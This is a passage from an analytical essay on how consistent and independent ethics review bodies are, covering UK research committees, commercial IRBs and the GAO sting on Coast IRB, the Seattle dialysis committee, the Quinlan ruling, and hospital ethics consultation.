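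The ShED figures also come from an early stage of review, and provisional opinions can hide disagreement. When the WHEAT committees first responded, ten of the 12 asked questions before deciding, so two committees picked at random would have agreed 68% of the time. Once they had the answers and had to decide, agreement fell to 59%. The committees in ShED 19 and 20 never reached that stage. Trace and Kolstoe think these committees' final decisions would probably have been different if the committees had been able to talk to the researchers.

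### Scoring the reasons

Trace and Kolstoe note that several earlier studies had found committees fairly consistent in their final opinions but inconsistent in their reasons. This can happen because committees that approve nearly every study will reach the same final opinion even if one wants a new consent form and another wants a different control group.

The last column of the table measures this second kind of consistency. Trace and Kolstoe sorted the comments in the minutes into themes, such as "limits of confidentiality being clear to participants". They defined a "top theme" as one that more than half the committees discussed, although their lists include a few that exactly half discussed. A committee's score is the fraction of the themes it raised that were top themes, so a committee that raised only common concerns would score 1.

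The averages were low, and only one committee in the three exercises scored above 0.5. It raised ten themes about WHEAT, six of them top themes, for a score of 0.60. In ShED 19 the committees raised 130 different themes, but only eight came up in more than half the committees. Many of the rest were requests to clarify the information sheet or other paperwork. A researcher's list of required changes therefore depended heavily on which committee wrote it.

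However, the score is a poor measure of a single committee's quality. Trace and Kolstoe say that the ratio corrects for the number of themes a committee raises, but it does so only in part. One ShED 19 committee raised nine themes, including four of the eight top themes, and scored 0.44. Another raised 35, including five of the eight, and scored 0.14. The second committee raised more of the top themes but scored much lower because it also raised 30 others. Even if its 35 themes had included all eight top themes, it would have scored only 0.23. Some of its extra comments may have been trivial, but it may also have found a serious flaw that the other committees missed.

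Two committees also score as consistent even if they discuss the same subject and reach opposite conclusions, because Trace and Kolstoe did not separate positive comments from negative ones. Opt-out consent was a top theme because all 12 WHEAT committees discussed it, but it was also the issue they disagreed on.

### A brain-injury study in 18 countries

Boards look more consistent when the study is less controversial. CENTER-TBI, a large European study of traumatic brain injury, mainly observed patients during and after their normal treatment. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* (Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues, 2020) examined how 66 hospital centres in 18 countries obtained approval for it. The boards refused none of the submissions.

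The 66 approvals are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. In five of the countries, a single central approval covered every centre, so there were fewer than 66 separate decisions. The boards also disagreed about what kind of study it was. Those in 14 countries classed it as observational, while those in France and Hungary classed it as interventional, meaning that researchers would do more to patients than observe them. In Serbia it counted as both, and the Dutch called it observational with diagnostic interventions. Timmers and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a board regarded the extra blood samples, brain scans and follow-up tests as part of normal care.

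Boards in eight countries approved the protocol in the first round, while those in the other ten took two or three rounds. The time from submission to a centre's final approval ranged from one day in Serbia and Romania to 535 days at one British centre. Not all of this variation reflects ethical disagreement. A national committee reviewed the protocol for all nine British centres, and the local reviews that followed mainly checked whether each hospital could carry out the study, yet the centres took between 58 and 535 days. In Denmark and Norway, the researchers accounted for about two-thirds of the time before the main approval.

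Approvals in such studies may not be independent either. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* (Kästner, Behre and colleagues, 2015) describes two protocols, one submitted to 19 boards and the other to 16, almost all in Germany. The first study would test children for a rare inherited disease, and the second would test a device for removing blood clots from stroke patients. No board objected to either. But for each study, the board at the coordinating hospital had to approve the protocol before it went to the others. The two coordinating boards asked for 19 and 15 changes, while no later board asked for more than ten. In each study, two boards accepted an earlier decision without reviewing the protocol themselves.

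The later boards may have asked for less because the first had already fixed the main problems, or because they trusted its judgment. Either way, we can infer little from their approvals about what they would have decided alone. Their requests were also mostly minor. Of the 65 changes that boards requested to the consent documents, 23 concerned readability, grammar and wording, and only two concerned the risks of the intervention.

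The same article gives a more revealing American example, in which McWilliams and colleagues submitted a genetic study of cystic fibrosis to 31 boards. Seven decided that it carried only minimal risk and allowed a faster review, while the other 24 gave it a full review. The faster reviews took an average of 32 days and the full reviews 82. By the formula above, two of these boards chosen at random would have agreed 64% of the time about which kind of review the study needed.

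### Why boards disagree

Timmers and colleagues attribute much of the variation in Europe to differences in national law, culture and moral values. This is plausible for CENTER-TBI, since France and the Netherlands can reasonably have different rules about what counts as an intervention. Local populations may matter too, because a risk that is acceptable at a large hospital may be less acceptable at a small one with no specialist on call.

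Local conditions explain little of the disagreement in England. The ShED committees worked under the same law and authority, and they read the same application about the same patients. They also had a common template listing ten areas to consider, from scientific design to informed consent. Yet in ShED 19 they disagreed about whether the UK's Human Tissue Act covered the samples, because they interpreted the word "storage" in the Act differently.

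Vague criteria are a better explanation. Like the Common Rule, the template has no formula for weighing risk against benefit, so two committees could follow it faithfully and reach opposite verdicts. Plous and Herzog recommended more training for reviewers and a more standardised process. Some writers whom Trace and Kolstoe cite go further and argue that authorities should aim only for "code consistency", meaning that every committee applies the written rules the same way. Trace and Kolstoe agree that this would be easier to achieve, but reply that new research keeps raising moral problems committees cannot avoid. An agreed definition of "storage" would have settled one dispute in ShED 19, but not the question whether a trial of alternative medicine should have a placebo group.

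Individual members probably account for many of the smaller differences. Trace and Kolstoe suspected that some comments on the information sheets reflected the preferences of a committee or even of one person. Varga describes a workshop at which people gave widely different scores to the harms and benefits of the same animal experiments. But minutes rarely show who persuaded whom. To separate the effect of individual members from a committee's settled habits, such as the local precedents that Stark found, researchers would have to give the same committee the same protocol twice with different members present. None of these experiments did that. Studies of judges come closer, because judges mostly decide alone.

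Sometimes the members understand the criteria and the facts but disagree about what is right. The three committees that refused WHEAT had a clear reason and had heard the researchers' defence of opt-out consent, so more training would not necessarily have changed their minds. Animal research raises similar conflicts. *How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish study in which some committee members were willing to use more animals if each suffered less, while about a third rejected that trade-off. Both positions are reasonable, and they will produce different verdicts on the same protocol.

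If the rules allowed only one correct decision on each study, at least three of the 12 committees that reviewed WHEAT were wrong, as were at least six of the 15 that reviewed ShED 19. Even if reasonable people could decide either way, the babies' parents and the researchers would still have had good grounds for complaint, because whether the trial went ahead depended on which committee happened to review it.

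The evidence does not show how much each cause contributes, and newer research has done little to settle the question. Milford and colleagues searched for empirical studies published between December 2012 and June 2024 on how animal research committees decide. The 12 studies they included suggest that vague guidance, group dynamics and members' differing values influence decisions, but none gave the same protocol to several committees and compared their verdicts.

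### One board for many sites

A simpler way to stop boards from contradicting each other is to use only one. In the United States, NIH policy and the revised Common Rule now generally require a single board to review a study with several American sites, which has brought commercial boards more work. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* found that boards given identical protocols sometimes demanded conflicting changes. A trial that follows different rules at different hospitals may be hard to interpret, and patients at one site may get safeguards that patients at another do not.

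Timmers and colleagues also want central approval to be enough, to avoid duplicate work, though it is uncertain how much time this would save. In the CENTER-TBI study, the median wait was 50 days for centres that needed only a local board's approval, 98 days where one central approval covered the whole country, and 189 days where a full local review followed the central one.

But using a single board does not resolve the underlying disagreement. Suppose WHEAT ran at 12 hospitals, each with one of the 12 committees in the exercise. If every committee decided for its own hospital, nine hospitals would take part and three would not, and everyone could see that the committees disagreed. If one committee chosen at random decided for them all, there would be a 75% chance that all 12 hospitals took part and a 25% chance that none did. That single verdict would look more authoritative, but it would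 be no more likely to be correct.

Using one board also removes a chance to catch mistakes. Suppose a consent form hides a serious risk and each board has a 30% chance of missing it. If five boards review the form independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.2%. But more boards also make a needless objection more likely. If each board has a 10% chance of demanding a change that would damage the study, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five will do so. Real boards are also less independent, because they share training and guidance and sometimes defer to one another. Several reviews are therefore most useful when missing a danger would be much worse than delaying or spoiling a good study, and when the boards judge independently.

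A country that keeps single-board review could still measure how much its boards disagree by sending a small sample of protocols to a second board, as the HRA does in its ShED exercises. This would not delay the studies. The HRA uses the results to decide what training and guidance its committees need. If the second board did not know its review was a test, as in WHEAT, the results would be more realistic.

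Such checks would measure reliability, but they could not show which board was right. *The IRB Review System*, in APS Observer, argues that counting the problems boards find would not show this either, because a board can find many problems without making participants safer. It suggests comparing the rate of harmful incidents in research from one decade to the next.

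## Research boards paid by the companies they review

When one board reviews a drug trial for every site, the company that hopes to sell the drug often chooses the board. It often picks an independent board, meaning one that belongs to no organisation that conducts or sponsors research. People also call these commercial boards, although they can be non-profits.

### How the business works

Suppose a drug company wants to run the psychiatrist's depression trial at 40 private clinics that have no boards. As the trial's sponsor, the company hires an independent board and pays for the review. If the trial also includes hospitals with their own boards, the sponsor can ask them to leave the review to the independent board. Each hospital that agrees then signs an agreement with that board dividing their responsibilities.

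The board has a reason to keep the sponsor happy. If it approves the trial, it will have more paid work as the sponsor adds clinics, changes the protocol and comes back for yearly reviews. If it refuses, it loses that work, and the sponsor may take its next trial to a competing board.

The first independent board opened in 1968, according to GAO, but a 1981 FDA rule helped create the market for such boards. It extended ethics review to research outside institutions, such as studies in doctors' private offices. The FDA said these researchers could use an existing board, a board set up by a body such as a community hospital, or even one created by the sponsor. Around 1989, drug companies' spending on trials overtook the NIH's entire budget, and the companies wanted quick reviews.

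Independent boards may approve studies faster than boards affiliated with institutions such as universities and hospitals. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) questioned 11 organisations that run boards, six independent and five affiliated. Two independent boards said they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two affiliated boards said they took about 18. These are too few boards to establish a general difference, but the experts GAO interviewed gave plausible reasons for one. Independent boards can pay their members and often meet at least once a week, whereas most members of affiliated boards are unpaid volunteers with other jobs.

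Part of the difference may come from what the boards examine. Some articles that GAO reviewed suggest university boards also try to improve a study's design, and universities may require a separate scientific review. A quicker board may be less likely to notice a flaw such as poor blinding in the psychiatrist's trial, even if it is careful.

### Half the research and two companies

Independent boards reviewed 25% of investigational drug research in 2012 and 48% in 2021, when they overtook university boards. GAO took these figures from forms that sponsors submit to the FDA voluntarily, and the forms don't cover medical devices. FDA officials warned that the pandemic may have reduced research at universities and hospitals in 2020 and 2021. According to GAO's later updates, the FDA's own assessment, completed in May 2024, also found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical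 research the agency regulates.

Few organisations do all this work. In April 2021, 31 organisations ran the independent boards, which made up 2% of American boards. GAO estimated that 19 of the 31 were still operating independent boards by the time it finished its review. Private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, had been merging these organisations.

In 2021 two companies, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the drug research that independent boards reviewed. That was 44% to 49% of all investigational drug research, depending on whether one counts individual investigations or whole drug applications. WCG began in 2012 with the merger of Western IRB and Copernicus Group, and has since bought four more boards. Advarra, where Luke Gelinas works, began in 2017 with the merger of Chesapeake and Schulman Associates, which had already bought six boards between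 them. Advarra later bought three more. Both companies' ownership was still unsettled when GAO wrote. In October 2021 WCG withdrew plans for a stock market listing, and in early 2022 Advarra's owner was exploring a sale or listing.

Consolidation could improve or worsen the boards' incentives. A review company with a large share of the market can better afford to lose a client, and a sponsor it refuses has fewer other boards to turn to. But private equity owners want growth before they sell, and most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that pressure for profit or speed might distract boards from possible harm to participants. If one of these companies regularly missed a kind of problem, that would also affect a large part of American drug research.

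### The undercover test

In 2008 GAO investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. They wrote a vague protocol for testing the device on people and sent it to three independent boards. Kutz (2009) described the results to a House subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*.

One board, Coast IRB of Colorado Springs, asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level. It then approved the study unanimously and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, so Coast did not assess the risk further. A search of the FDA's online database would have shown no such clearance. The protocol also mentioned tests on animals, but Coast never asked for the results.

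The other two boards refused. One asked for the animal results, and an employee later called the protocol "junk". The other rejected it unanimously, and one member told GAO it was the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, replied that boards did not have to check applicants' credentials and that his board had no reason to doubt these, BioWorld reported. This is a fair defence on the forged licence, which none of the three boards questioned. It doesn't explain why Coast approved the protocol, since the other two boards found serious problems just by reading it.

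In April 2009 Coast agreed to stop reviewing new studies of FDA-regulated products and to allow no new participants in existing ones. It was then overseeing about 300 studies by some 3,000 investigators. According to FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009), Coast had failed to determine that the risks of the fake study were minimised or reasonable. The agency also said it had no specific knowledge that participants in Coast's real studies lacked protection. Several important customers left anyway, and Coast announced within weeks that it would close, as Koustas (2009) reported in *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*.

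The customers' reaction suggests that a reputation for carelessness can ruin a commercial board. This gives boards a reason to be strict, but only if customers can find out which boards are careless. Coast's customers stayed until GAO exposed its carelessness. According to figures presented at the hearing, Coast had rejected just one of 356 proposals over five years, and its revenue had more than doubled since 2004.

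The test shows that a commercial board could approve a dangerous study, but not how many would. GAO deliberately chose three boards with light paperwork requirements. Even if it had picked them at random, one approval out of three would be consistent with an approval rate anywhere from about 1% to 91% among independent boards. GAO didn't send the protocol to any university boards, so the test can't show whether they would have done better.

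### Trying another board

Kutz said that if GAO's company had been real, it could have used Coast's approval to begin testing the device on people. The other boards' refusals would not have prevented this. BioWorld reported that Bart Stupak, a congressman whose committee had requested the test, wanted to know whether researchers were "IRB shopping", or choosing boards by how quickly and cheaply they approve studies. The test showed that a sponsor could get a study approved this way, but not how often sponsors do so.

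If a sponsor can shop for approval, having more boards makes a risky consent form more likely to pass. Suppose five boards each have an independent 30% chance of missing a risk hidden in the form. The chance that all five miss it is about 0.2%, but if the sponsor needs only one approval and can try all five, the chance that the form gets through is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

Researchers and sponsors can also have honest reasons to try a second board. A researcher turned down by one of the three committees that refused the WHEAT trial might reasonably have wanted another opinion. American sponsors have no higher body to appeal to, but they can use a second board as an informal court of appeal. Only the sponsor can do this, so a participant who thinks a board was too lenient can't ask another board to overrule it.

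A simple safeguard would be to make sponsors tell a second board about any earlier refusal and the reasons for it. The second board could still approve the study, but it would know what the first had objected to.

### The fictitious board

GAO also set up a fictitious research ethics board. The investigators gave it a mailbox as its address, registered it online with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and advertised it with the words "Fast Approval!" and "HHS approved". A real company submitted a protocol and asked the board to approve an additional clinic for an ongoing trial that involved invasive surgery. Five other companies made enquiries.

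The fake board could have approved the clinic's trial without registering, because the trial was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product. The investigators declined the work and destroyed the documents. They then used their board to obtain a federal assurance for their fictitious device company. An organisation must file an assurance, which is a promise to follow the rules, before it can receive federal money for research on people.

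The department told GAO that three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month and did not check whether the information was true. Officials said further checks would not be worthwhile even with more staff, because fraud would probably be discovered when the company applied for funding. But one of the boards that refused the device study told GAO that the assurance number on the company's website had made the company look credible. OHRP later added a warning to its website that neither registration nor an assurance means OHRP has evaluated a board's competence.

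### Who inspects the boards

The FDA and OHRP inspect the roughly 2,300 American boards, and many boards answer to both. GAO compiled their records for the fiscal years 2010 to 2021:

| | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Boards under its oversight in 2021 | 1,481 | 2,149 |
| Inspections completed | 1,599 | 88 |
| Routine inspections among them | 1,469 | 29 |
| Research examined per inspection | Up to 3 protocols | 30–50 studies |
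| Boards restricted as a result | 8 | 0 |

The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year, enough to reach each organisation about once every eight years. OHRP's inspections are more thorough and include watching a board meet, but it aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year and averaged fewer. OHRP had considered its authority over independent boards unclear before 2018, so it didn't complete its first routine inspection of one until 2022, when it found breaches of the rules.

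Both agencies choose which boards to inspect partly by how much research they review, but they rely on the boards' own figures. One organisation with eight boards reported its total number of protocols for each board, which overstated its workload eightfold.

The FDA's 2024 assessment found a worse mismatch, with independent boards reviewing about half of the research but making up less than 5% of the boards selected for inspection. Inspecting every board once every five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times as many as the FDA conducts. It therefore plans to inspect independent boards at least every five years and to set no fixed schedule for the rest. In December 2025 it was still identifying which boards were independent, according to GAO. OHRP said staff cuts had slowed its own improvements.

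More inspections would probably catch more boards that keep poor records, but they might not catch lenient ones. In its formal letters to boards, the FDA most often cited inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. GAO now lists its recommendation on measuring boards' effectiveness as implemented, although the agencies adopted no new measure.

### Incentive and evidence

Commercial boards clearly have an incentive to please sponsors, but the evidence of actual capture is much weaker.

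In a press release, *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023), Senator Elizabeth Warren presented the claim that private equity had created panels "beholden to their clients" as one of GAO's findings. GAO was reporting the opinion of some of the people it interviewed. Warren also criticised independent boards for not making routine visits to research sites. Only two of the six independent boards told GAO they made such visits, compared with four of the five affiliated boards. But those four routinely visited only their own institutions' research, not the studies they reviewed for others. Distance from the research may therefore explain the gap just as well as profit does.

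The FDA's inspection results look more damaging. The agency found problems serious enough for official action in 7% of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4% overall and 10% for boards that belonged to private organisations such as research foundations. However, it doesn't choose boards at random, since complaints and past findings can lead to an inspection, and much of what it finds concerns paperwork.

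Stupak also cited a real trial of the antibiotic Ketek. He said that Copernicus, one of the two companies that later formed WCG, had let the trial continue without examining reports of fraud. If so, this was a serious failure, but negligence could explain it as easily as a wish to keep a client. In-house boards fail too, as OHRP found at the New York State Psychiatric Institute.

None of this shows that commercial boards protect participants less well than university boards do. GAO hoped a good measure of effectiveness would let the agencies assess how the growth of independent boards had affected participants, which implies that they could not do so in 2023.

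Researchers could compare the two kinds of board by secretly sending the same flawed protocols to both. If one kind approved 10% of bad protocols and the other approved 20%, researchers would need about 200 reviews from each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. There are only about 19 independent organisations, so each would have to review about ten fake protocols and might start to recognise them.

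### The boards' safeguards

Independent boards say they keep their business interests separate from ethical review. The safeguards they described to GAO include barring members from owning shares in the company, keeping sales staff off the board and out of its meetings, and denying investors access to protocols. GAO also heard that boards with private equity investment had well-trained staff. All the major independent boards are accredited.

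These safeguards are sensible, but some experts told GAO that there was no evidence they lead to more ethical decisions. A firewall can stop a salesperson from pressing a member to approve a study, but members still know that sponsors pay for the reviews, and the company that runs the board still decides how many staff it has and how fast it must work.

The boards' best defence may be that two of the three commercial boards in GAO's test turned away a paying customer. This suggests that the financial incentive to approve studies doesn't always determine their decisions.

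### The conflict inside universities

A university board doesn't depend on a sponsor's fees, but its members review their colleagues, whose grants help fund the university. The university may also own shares in a sponsor or receive gifts from one. Redman (2023) notes in *Rebalancing commercial and public interests in prioritizing biomedical, social and environmental aspects* that a board's reviews can help or harm the institution that employs most of the reviewers. Neither the Common Rule nor the FDA's regulations require boards to manage these institutional conflicts.

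Individual members don't always obey the rule against deciding on studies in which they have an interest. GAO cites a 2015 survey of academic board members by Campbell and colleagues. Among those who said they had conflicts, 20% did not always disclose them, down from 45% in 2005, and 25% had voted on a protocol despite having a conflict.

Insiders can dominate animal research committees. Hansen and colleagues analysed the membership lists of 21 committees at the American institutions with the most NIH funding. On average, 67% of members were animal researchers, 15% were vets, 10% had no tie to the institution and 8% were non-scientists. About 93% of chairs were animal researchers. The average committee had 23 members, about 15 of them animal researchers. The committees decide by majority, so the animal researchers could outvote everyone else.

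Two of the three people who wrote the article listed PETA as an affiliation, though they declared no conflicts of interest. The affiliation matters more for their interpretation than for their numbers, which come from official records and are easy to check. The writers argue that committee members hesitate to criticise colleagues who will later vote on their own experiments. This is plausible, but they did not test whether committees with more researchers approve more protocols. Researchers may also dominate the committees because they are the ones who understand the experiments.

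In Plous and Herzog's experiment, outside committees gave harsher verdicts than the researchers' own committees, which provides some support for the idea that committees are more lenient toward their own institution's research. The experiment has limits, but it is more direct evidence of leniency than anything GAO found about commercial boards. If the same happens in human research, moving a study from a university's own board to a commercial one may replace one conflict of interest with another without making the review more lenient.

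Some countries limit insiders' votes. Hansen and colleagues report that lay people from outside the institution and animal welfare experts must make up half of each animal research committee in Sweden and a third in Australia. A public body could assign each study to a commercial board and collect the fee from the sponsor, so that the sponsor could no longer reward a lenient board with its next trial. The same body could send a university's protocols to another university's board, though that board would know less about the local patients and researchers. Having a public body assign auditors and collect their fees would also work for AI developers that now choose and pay their own auditors.

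## Hospital ethics committees that advise

Hospital ethics committees, like university research boards, review the work of colleagues, since most of their members work for the hospital whose care is in dispute. They deal with one patient at a time. In most places doctors and families may ignore their recommendations, although the committees' best-known forerunner had much more power.

### The Seattle committee

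A dialysis machine cleans the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. Before 1960 doctors could use it only for short illnesses, because every session destroyed an artery and a vein. *What Scribner Wrought* (Sanford 2010) recounts how Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, solved this with a U-shaped tube that stayed in the patient's arm. The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in January 1962 with three machines and room for about nine patients. More people than that were medically suitable, and those the center turned away would die.

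The doctors didn't want to choose among their own patients, so they asked the county medical society to appoint a committee. Shana Alexander (1962) described it in Life magazine. The committee's seven members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. They served anonymously and without pay, and knew the candidates only by number.

Doctors first screened out anyone medically or psychiatrically unsuitable, and they advised the committee to reject children and people over 45. They offered no other guidelines, and one of the doctors later said, "We really dumped it on them."

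The members decided to consider only residents of Washington state, whose taxes had helped pay for the research. This ruled out their first candidate, a doctor's wife from a neighbouring state. For everyone else they agreed to weigh age, sex, marital status, number of dependants, income, wealth, emotional stability, education and occupation, including what the person might still achieve.

Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. They had two places for five candidates. One was a housewife whose family could not afford to move to Seattle for the treatment. A chemist and an accountant had the best education, but they had also provided for their families, so their deaths would cost society less. The surgeon took a businessman's church work as a sign of character, which would help him cope with dialysis. The lawyer replied that it would also help him endure a lingering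 death. They chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children. Alexander concluded that a future candidate would do best to have many children and no money, and to fall ill when few others had the same disease.

Several members told her they had doubts. They knew only what each patient's own doctor had written, and some doctors wrote better than others. The state official said they were deciding "on a virtually intuitive basis". At their first meeting they had seriously discussed drawing straws, and the surgeon had been almost ready to vote for it.

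The Seattle committee claimed to choose for reasons, so it is fair to ask whether another committee would have made the same choices. Nobody would have expected that of a lottery, which would have given every candidate the same chance. There are ten ways to pick two people from five, so two committees choosing at random would pick the same pair one time in ten. Seattle had only one committee, so we can't tell from its record whether its choices were more reproducible than random ones.

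Critics were more worried about bias. In 1967 the physician David Sanders and the legal scholar Jesse Dukeminier accused the committee of measuring people by a "middle-class suburban value system". They wrote that the Pacific Northwest was no place "for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". All seven members could share the same bias, so it would not show up as disagreement. Sanders and Dukeminier thought any of the alternatives they had considered was better than comparing people's social worth case by case, though they did not claim to know the best method of selection.

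The committee stopped choosing patients because funding became easier to find, though nobody had settled which criteria were right. According to Sanford, by 1971 state funds, private insurance and donations could pay for every suitable patient whom doctors referred. In October 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to most Americans with permanent kidney failure. The Seattle criteria served as a lasting warning. In 2009 advisers to the Centers for Disease Control, considering who should get ventilators in a severe flu pandemic, cited the outcry over Seattle when they rejected overall social worth as a criterion.

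### The Quinlan ruling

The committees that later spread through American hospitals had a different task, which a court helped create. Karen Ann Quinlan was 22 and permanently unconscious, and a respirator kept her breathing. Her parents believed she would not have wanted this, but her neurologist refused to remove the respirator, and the hospital supported him. Her father asked a court for authority to have it removed. The legal scholar Norman Cantor recalls in *Marking the 40th Anniversary of In re Quinlan's Landmark Contribution* that every other party opposed the father, including the county prosecutor, who called removing the respirator homicide, and the guardian appointed to represent Karen.

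In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously sided with her father. Its judgment, *In Re Quinlan*, also set out a procedure for ending life support. If Karen's doctors concluded that she had no reasonable possibility of returning to a "cognitive, sapient state" and that life support should end, and her family and guardian agreed, the doctors were to consult the hospital's "Ethics Committee" or a similar body. If the committee agreed about her prospects, the hospital could withdraw life support and nobody involved would face civil or criminal liability.

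The judges took the idea from a 1975 article by a paediatrician, Dr Teel, who had described committees of doctors, social workers, lawyers and theologians reviewing ethical dilemmas. But they gave their committee the medical task of confirming a prognosis, while the family decided what Karen would have wanted. The committee was also more than advisory in effect, because its agreement gave everyone legal protection.

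The judges were most attracted by "the diffusion of professional responsibility for decision", which they compared to having several judges hear an appeal. They also hoped a committee would screen out cases in which a relative or doctor had unworthy motives. The Seattle surgeon had also found it a relief to share responsibility, and told Alexander that he slept better after deciding a committee case than after one of his own. But sharing a decision improves it only if the others know something different or are willing to disagree, and it can leave nobody answerable for a bad one.

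After doctors removed the respirator, Karen breathed on her own and lived until 1985, although doctors had expected her to die within a year. She never regained consciousness, so the prognosis that mattered under the ruling was correct.

### Accreditation

Hospitals across the country set up ethics committees largely because of the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits them. In 1992 it began to require a "mechanism to consider ethical issues in patient care", and most hospitals created a committee in response, according to *The Joint Commission's Updated Ethics Standards Spark Debate* (2023). In February 2023 the Joint Commission retired its separate standard on ethical issues, which alarmed many people in the field. From that August it again explicitly required a process that lets staff, patients and families address ethical issues. The Joint Commission's *Requirement for addressing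 ethical issues* describes this as reinforcing a longstanding expectation. Under the new wording, hospitals do not have to use a committee, and they decide what training the people involved should have.

Accreditation does little to check quality. Cynthia Barnard, a vice president at the hospital group Northwestern Memorial HealthCare, recalled that in 30 years of inspections, the inspectors usually didn't ask about ethics. Some confirmed that a process existed and that staff and patients could use it. None asked her about the consultants' qualifications or whether the hospital had evaluated their work.

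### A consultation from request to recommendation

Suppose a 74-year-old man has had a severe stroke and cannot breathe without a ventilator. His doctors expect no meaningful recovery and want to remove the ventilator. His daughter agrees, but his son wants treatment to continue.

In principle anyone involved can ask for an ethics consultation, including the patient, relatives and staff, but in practice hospitals differ. *Characterization of patients requiring inpatient hospital ethics consults*, a study of the University of California, Irvine's medical centre from 2017 to 2021, reports that the treating team initiated the consultations. In such a hospital, the son may need the doctors he disagrees with to request one.

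The whole committee may take the case, or it may send a small team or a single consultant. Irvine's team included several doctors and staff from nursing, spiritual services and the hospital's legal or risk management office. It usually met the treating team within 24 hours, and it met the patient only as needed.

The consultants then establish the facts. They can ask the son and daughter what their father believed, but they usually depend on the treating team for the medical facts. *Ethical framework to guide decisions of treatment over objection* (2023) describes consultations about patients who refused treatment, in which the consultants relied on the medical or surgical team to help judge how well a treatment might work and its risks. These judgments can decide the ethical question. For example, the consultants did not count a bone infection as life-threatening if antibiotics could control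 it for a while, even though the patient needed an amputation. They also discussed with psychiatrists how much distress forced treatment would cause the patient. If the stroke patient's doctors are too pessimistic about his recovery, the consultants probably will be too.

If the man could still make decisions, he would speak for himself. Otherwise a surrogate, meaning someone he has named or a close relative, tries to say what he would have chosen. Cantor points out that this often goes wrong, because many people leave vague instructions or none, and a surrogate may ignore clear wishes out of guilt or an irrational hope of recovery. Here the son and daughter each claim to know what their father would want, so the consultant would ask what he said and when.

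A typical recommendation covers the patient's medical situation, known or likely wishes, and quality of life, along with any relevant law and hospital policy. It also records where people agree. The consultant might suggest keeping the ventilator for another week and removing it if the man has not improved, which both children could perhaps accept. Much of this is closer to mediation than to judging. Two good consultants could reach different settlements for the same patient, because a settlement depends partly on who takes part and how tired they are.

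Neither the doctors nor the son has to follow the recommendation, and either side can go to court. In some places, such as Texas, a hospital committee's decision can be binding. Elsewhere, the usual hope is that everyone will agree before the case reaches court.

### Two national surveys

Ellen Fox, a doctor and ethics consultant, and her colleagues have twice surveyed a random sample of 600 American general hospitals, each time questioning the person most involved in each hospital's ethics work. They published the first survey in 2007 and the second in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021).

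| | 1999–2000 | 2017–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 87.4% | 77.1% |
| Hospitals with an ethics consultation service | 81% | 86.3% |
| Consultations about patients each year, nationally | about 36,000 | about 68,000 |
| Median consultations per hospital each year | 3 | 3 |
| Hospitals that formally evaluated their service | 28.0% | 19.1% |

The number of consultations nearly doubled while the median stayed at three per hospital a year, because the growth was in large hospitals. If about 4,000 hospitals have a consultation service, they average around 17 consultations a year, so a minority of hospitals must handle most of them. Among hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, 76% had a service, compared with 98% of those with 500 or more. In the Greenwall Foundation's *After 20 years concerns about hospital ethics consult services remain*, Fox calls small and large hospitals "two completely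 different worlds" and argues that small ones need a different approach.

A committee that hears three cases a year takes about 17 years to hear 50, so it will have few of the local precedents that Stark found research boards relying on. By then, the members who remember the early cases may have left.

Most consultants have little formal training. In the first survey, only 5% had completed a fellowship or a graduate degree in bioethics. Most were doctors, nurses or social workers who did consultations alongside their other work. About 29,000 people carried out the 36,000 consultations, little more than one each, although several people often work on the same case. Fox (2016) noted in *Strategies to Improve Health Care Ethics Consultation* that poor consultations might harm patients. Since the first survey, professional bodies have written standards, a code of ethics and a certification programme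 for consultants. Yet by the second survey, consultants' education level had not changed, and a smaller share of hospitals were checking their work.

These figures come from people describing their own services, who might overstate how much those services are evaluated. If so, the true share is below 19%.

### The trial in seven hospitals

In 2003 Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published the best-known randomised trial of ethics consultation. They studied 551 adults in the intensive care units of seven American hospitals. Each case involved a current or imminent conflict of values that could lead to incompatible treatment, such as a family wanting every possible treatment while the doctors wanted to keep the patient comfortable. They offered consultations to about half the patients and gave the rest usual care.

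*Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* (2003) describes a study in which researchers expected consultation to shorten patients' time in intensive care and in hospital without increasing deaths. Consistent with this, mortality did not differ significantly between the consultation and comparison groups. Among the patients who died before leaving hospital, those in the consultation group spent about three fewer days in hospital and about one and a half fewer in intensive care. Of the doctors, nurses, patients and relatives who gave their opinion, 87% found the consultations helpful. A later analysis estimated that consultations also reduced the cost of treating these patients.

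This trial is better evidence of an effect than anyone has for research ethics boards. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the effect arose because families in the consultation group were less insistent on treatment. The mortality result is reassuring, though with about 275 patients in each group the trial could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

It is harder to say whether the consultations led to morally better decisions. The trial counted treatment as non-beneficial if the patient died before leaving hospital. *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues, 2013) used a similar definition, counting life-sustaining treatment for patients who had spent five days in intensive care and did not survive to discharge. Doctors can apply either definition only after the patient has died. A week on a ventilator that gave a patient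 a one-in-five chance of recovery would count as non-beneficial if the patient then died in hospital.

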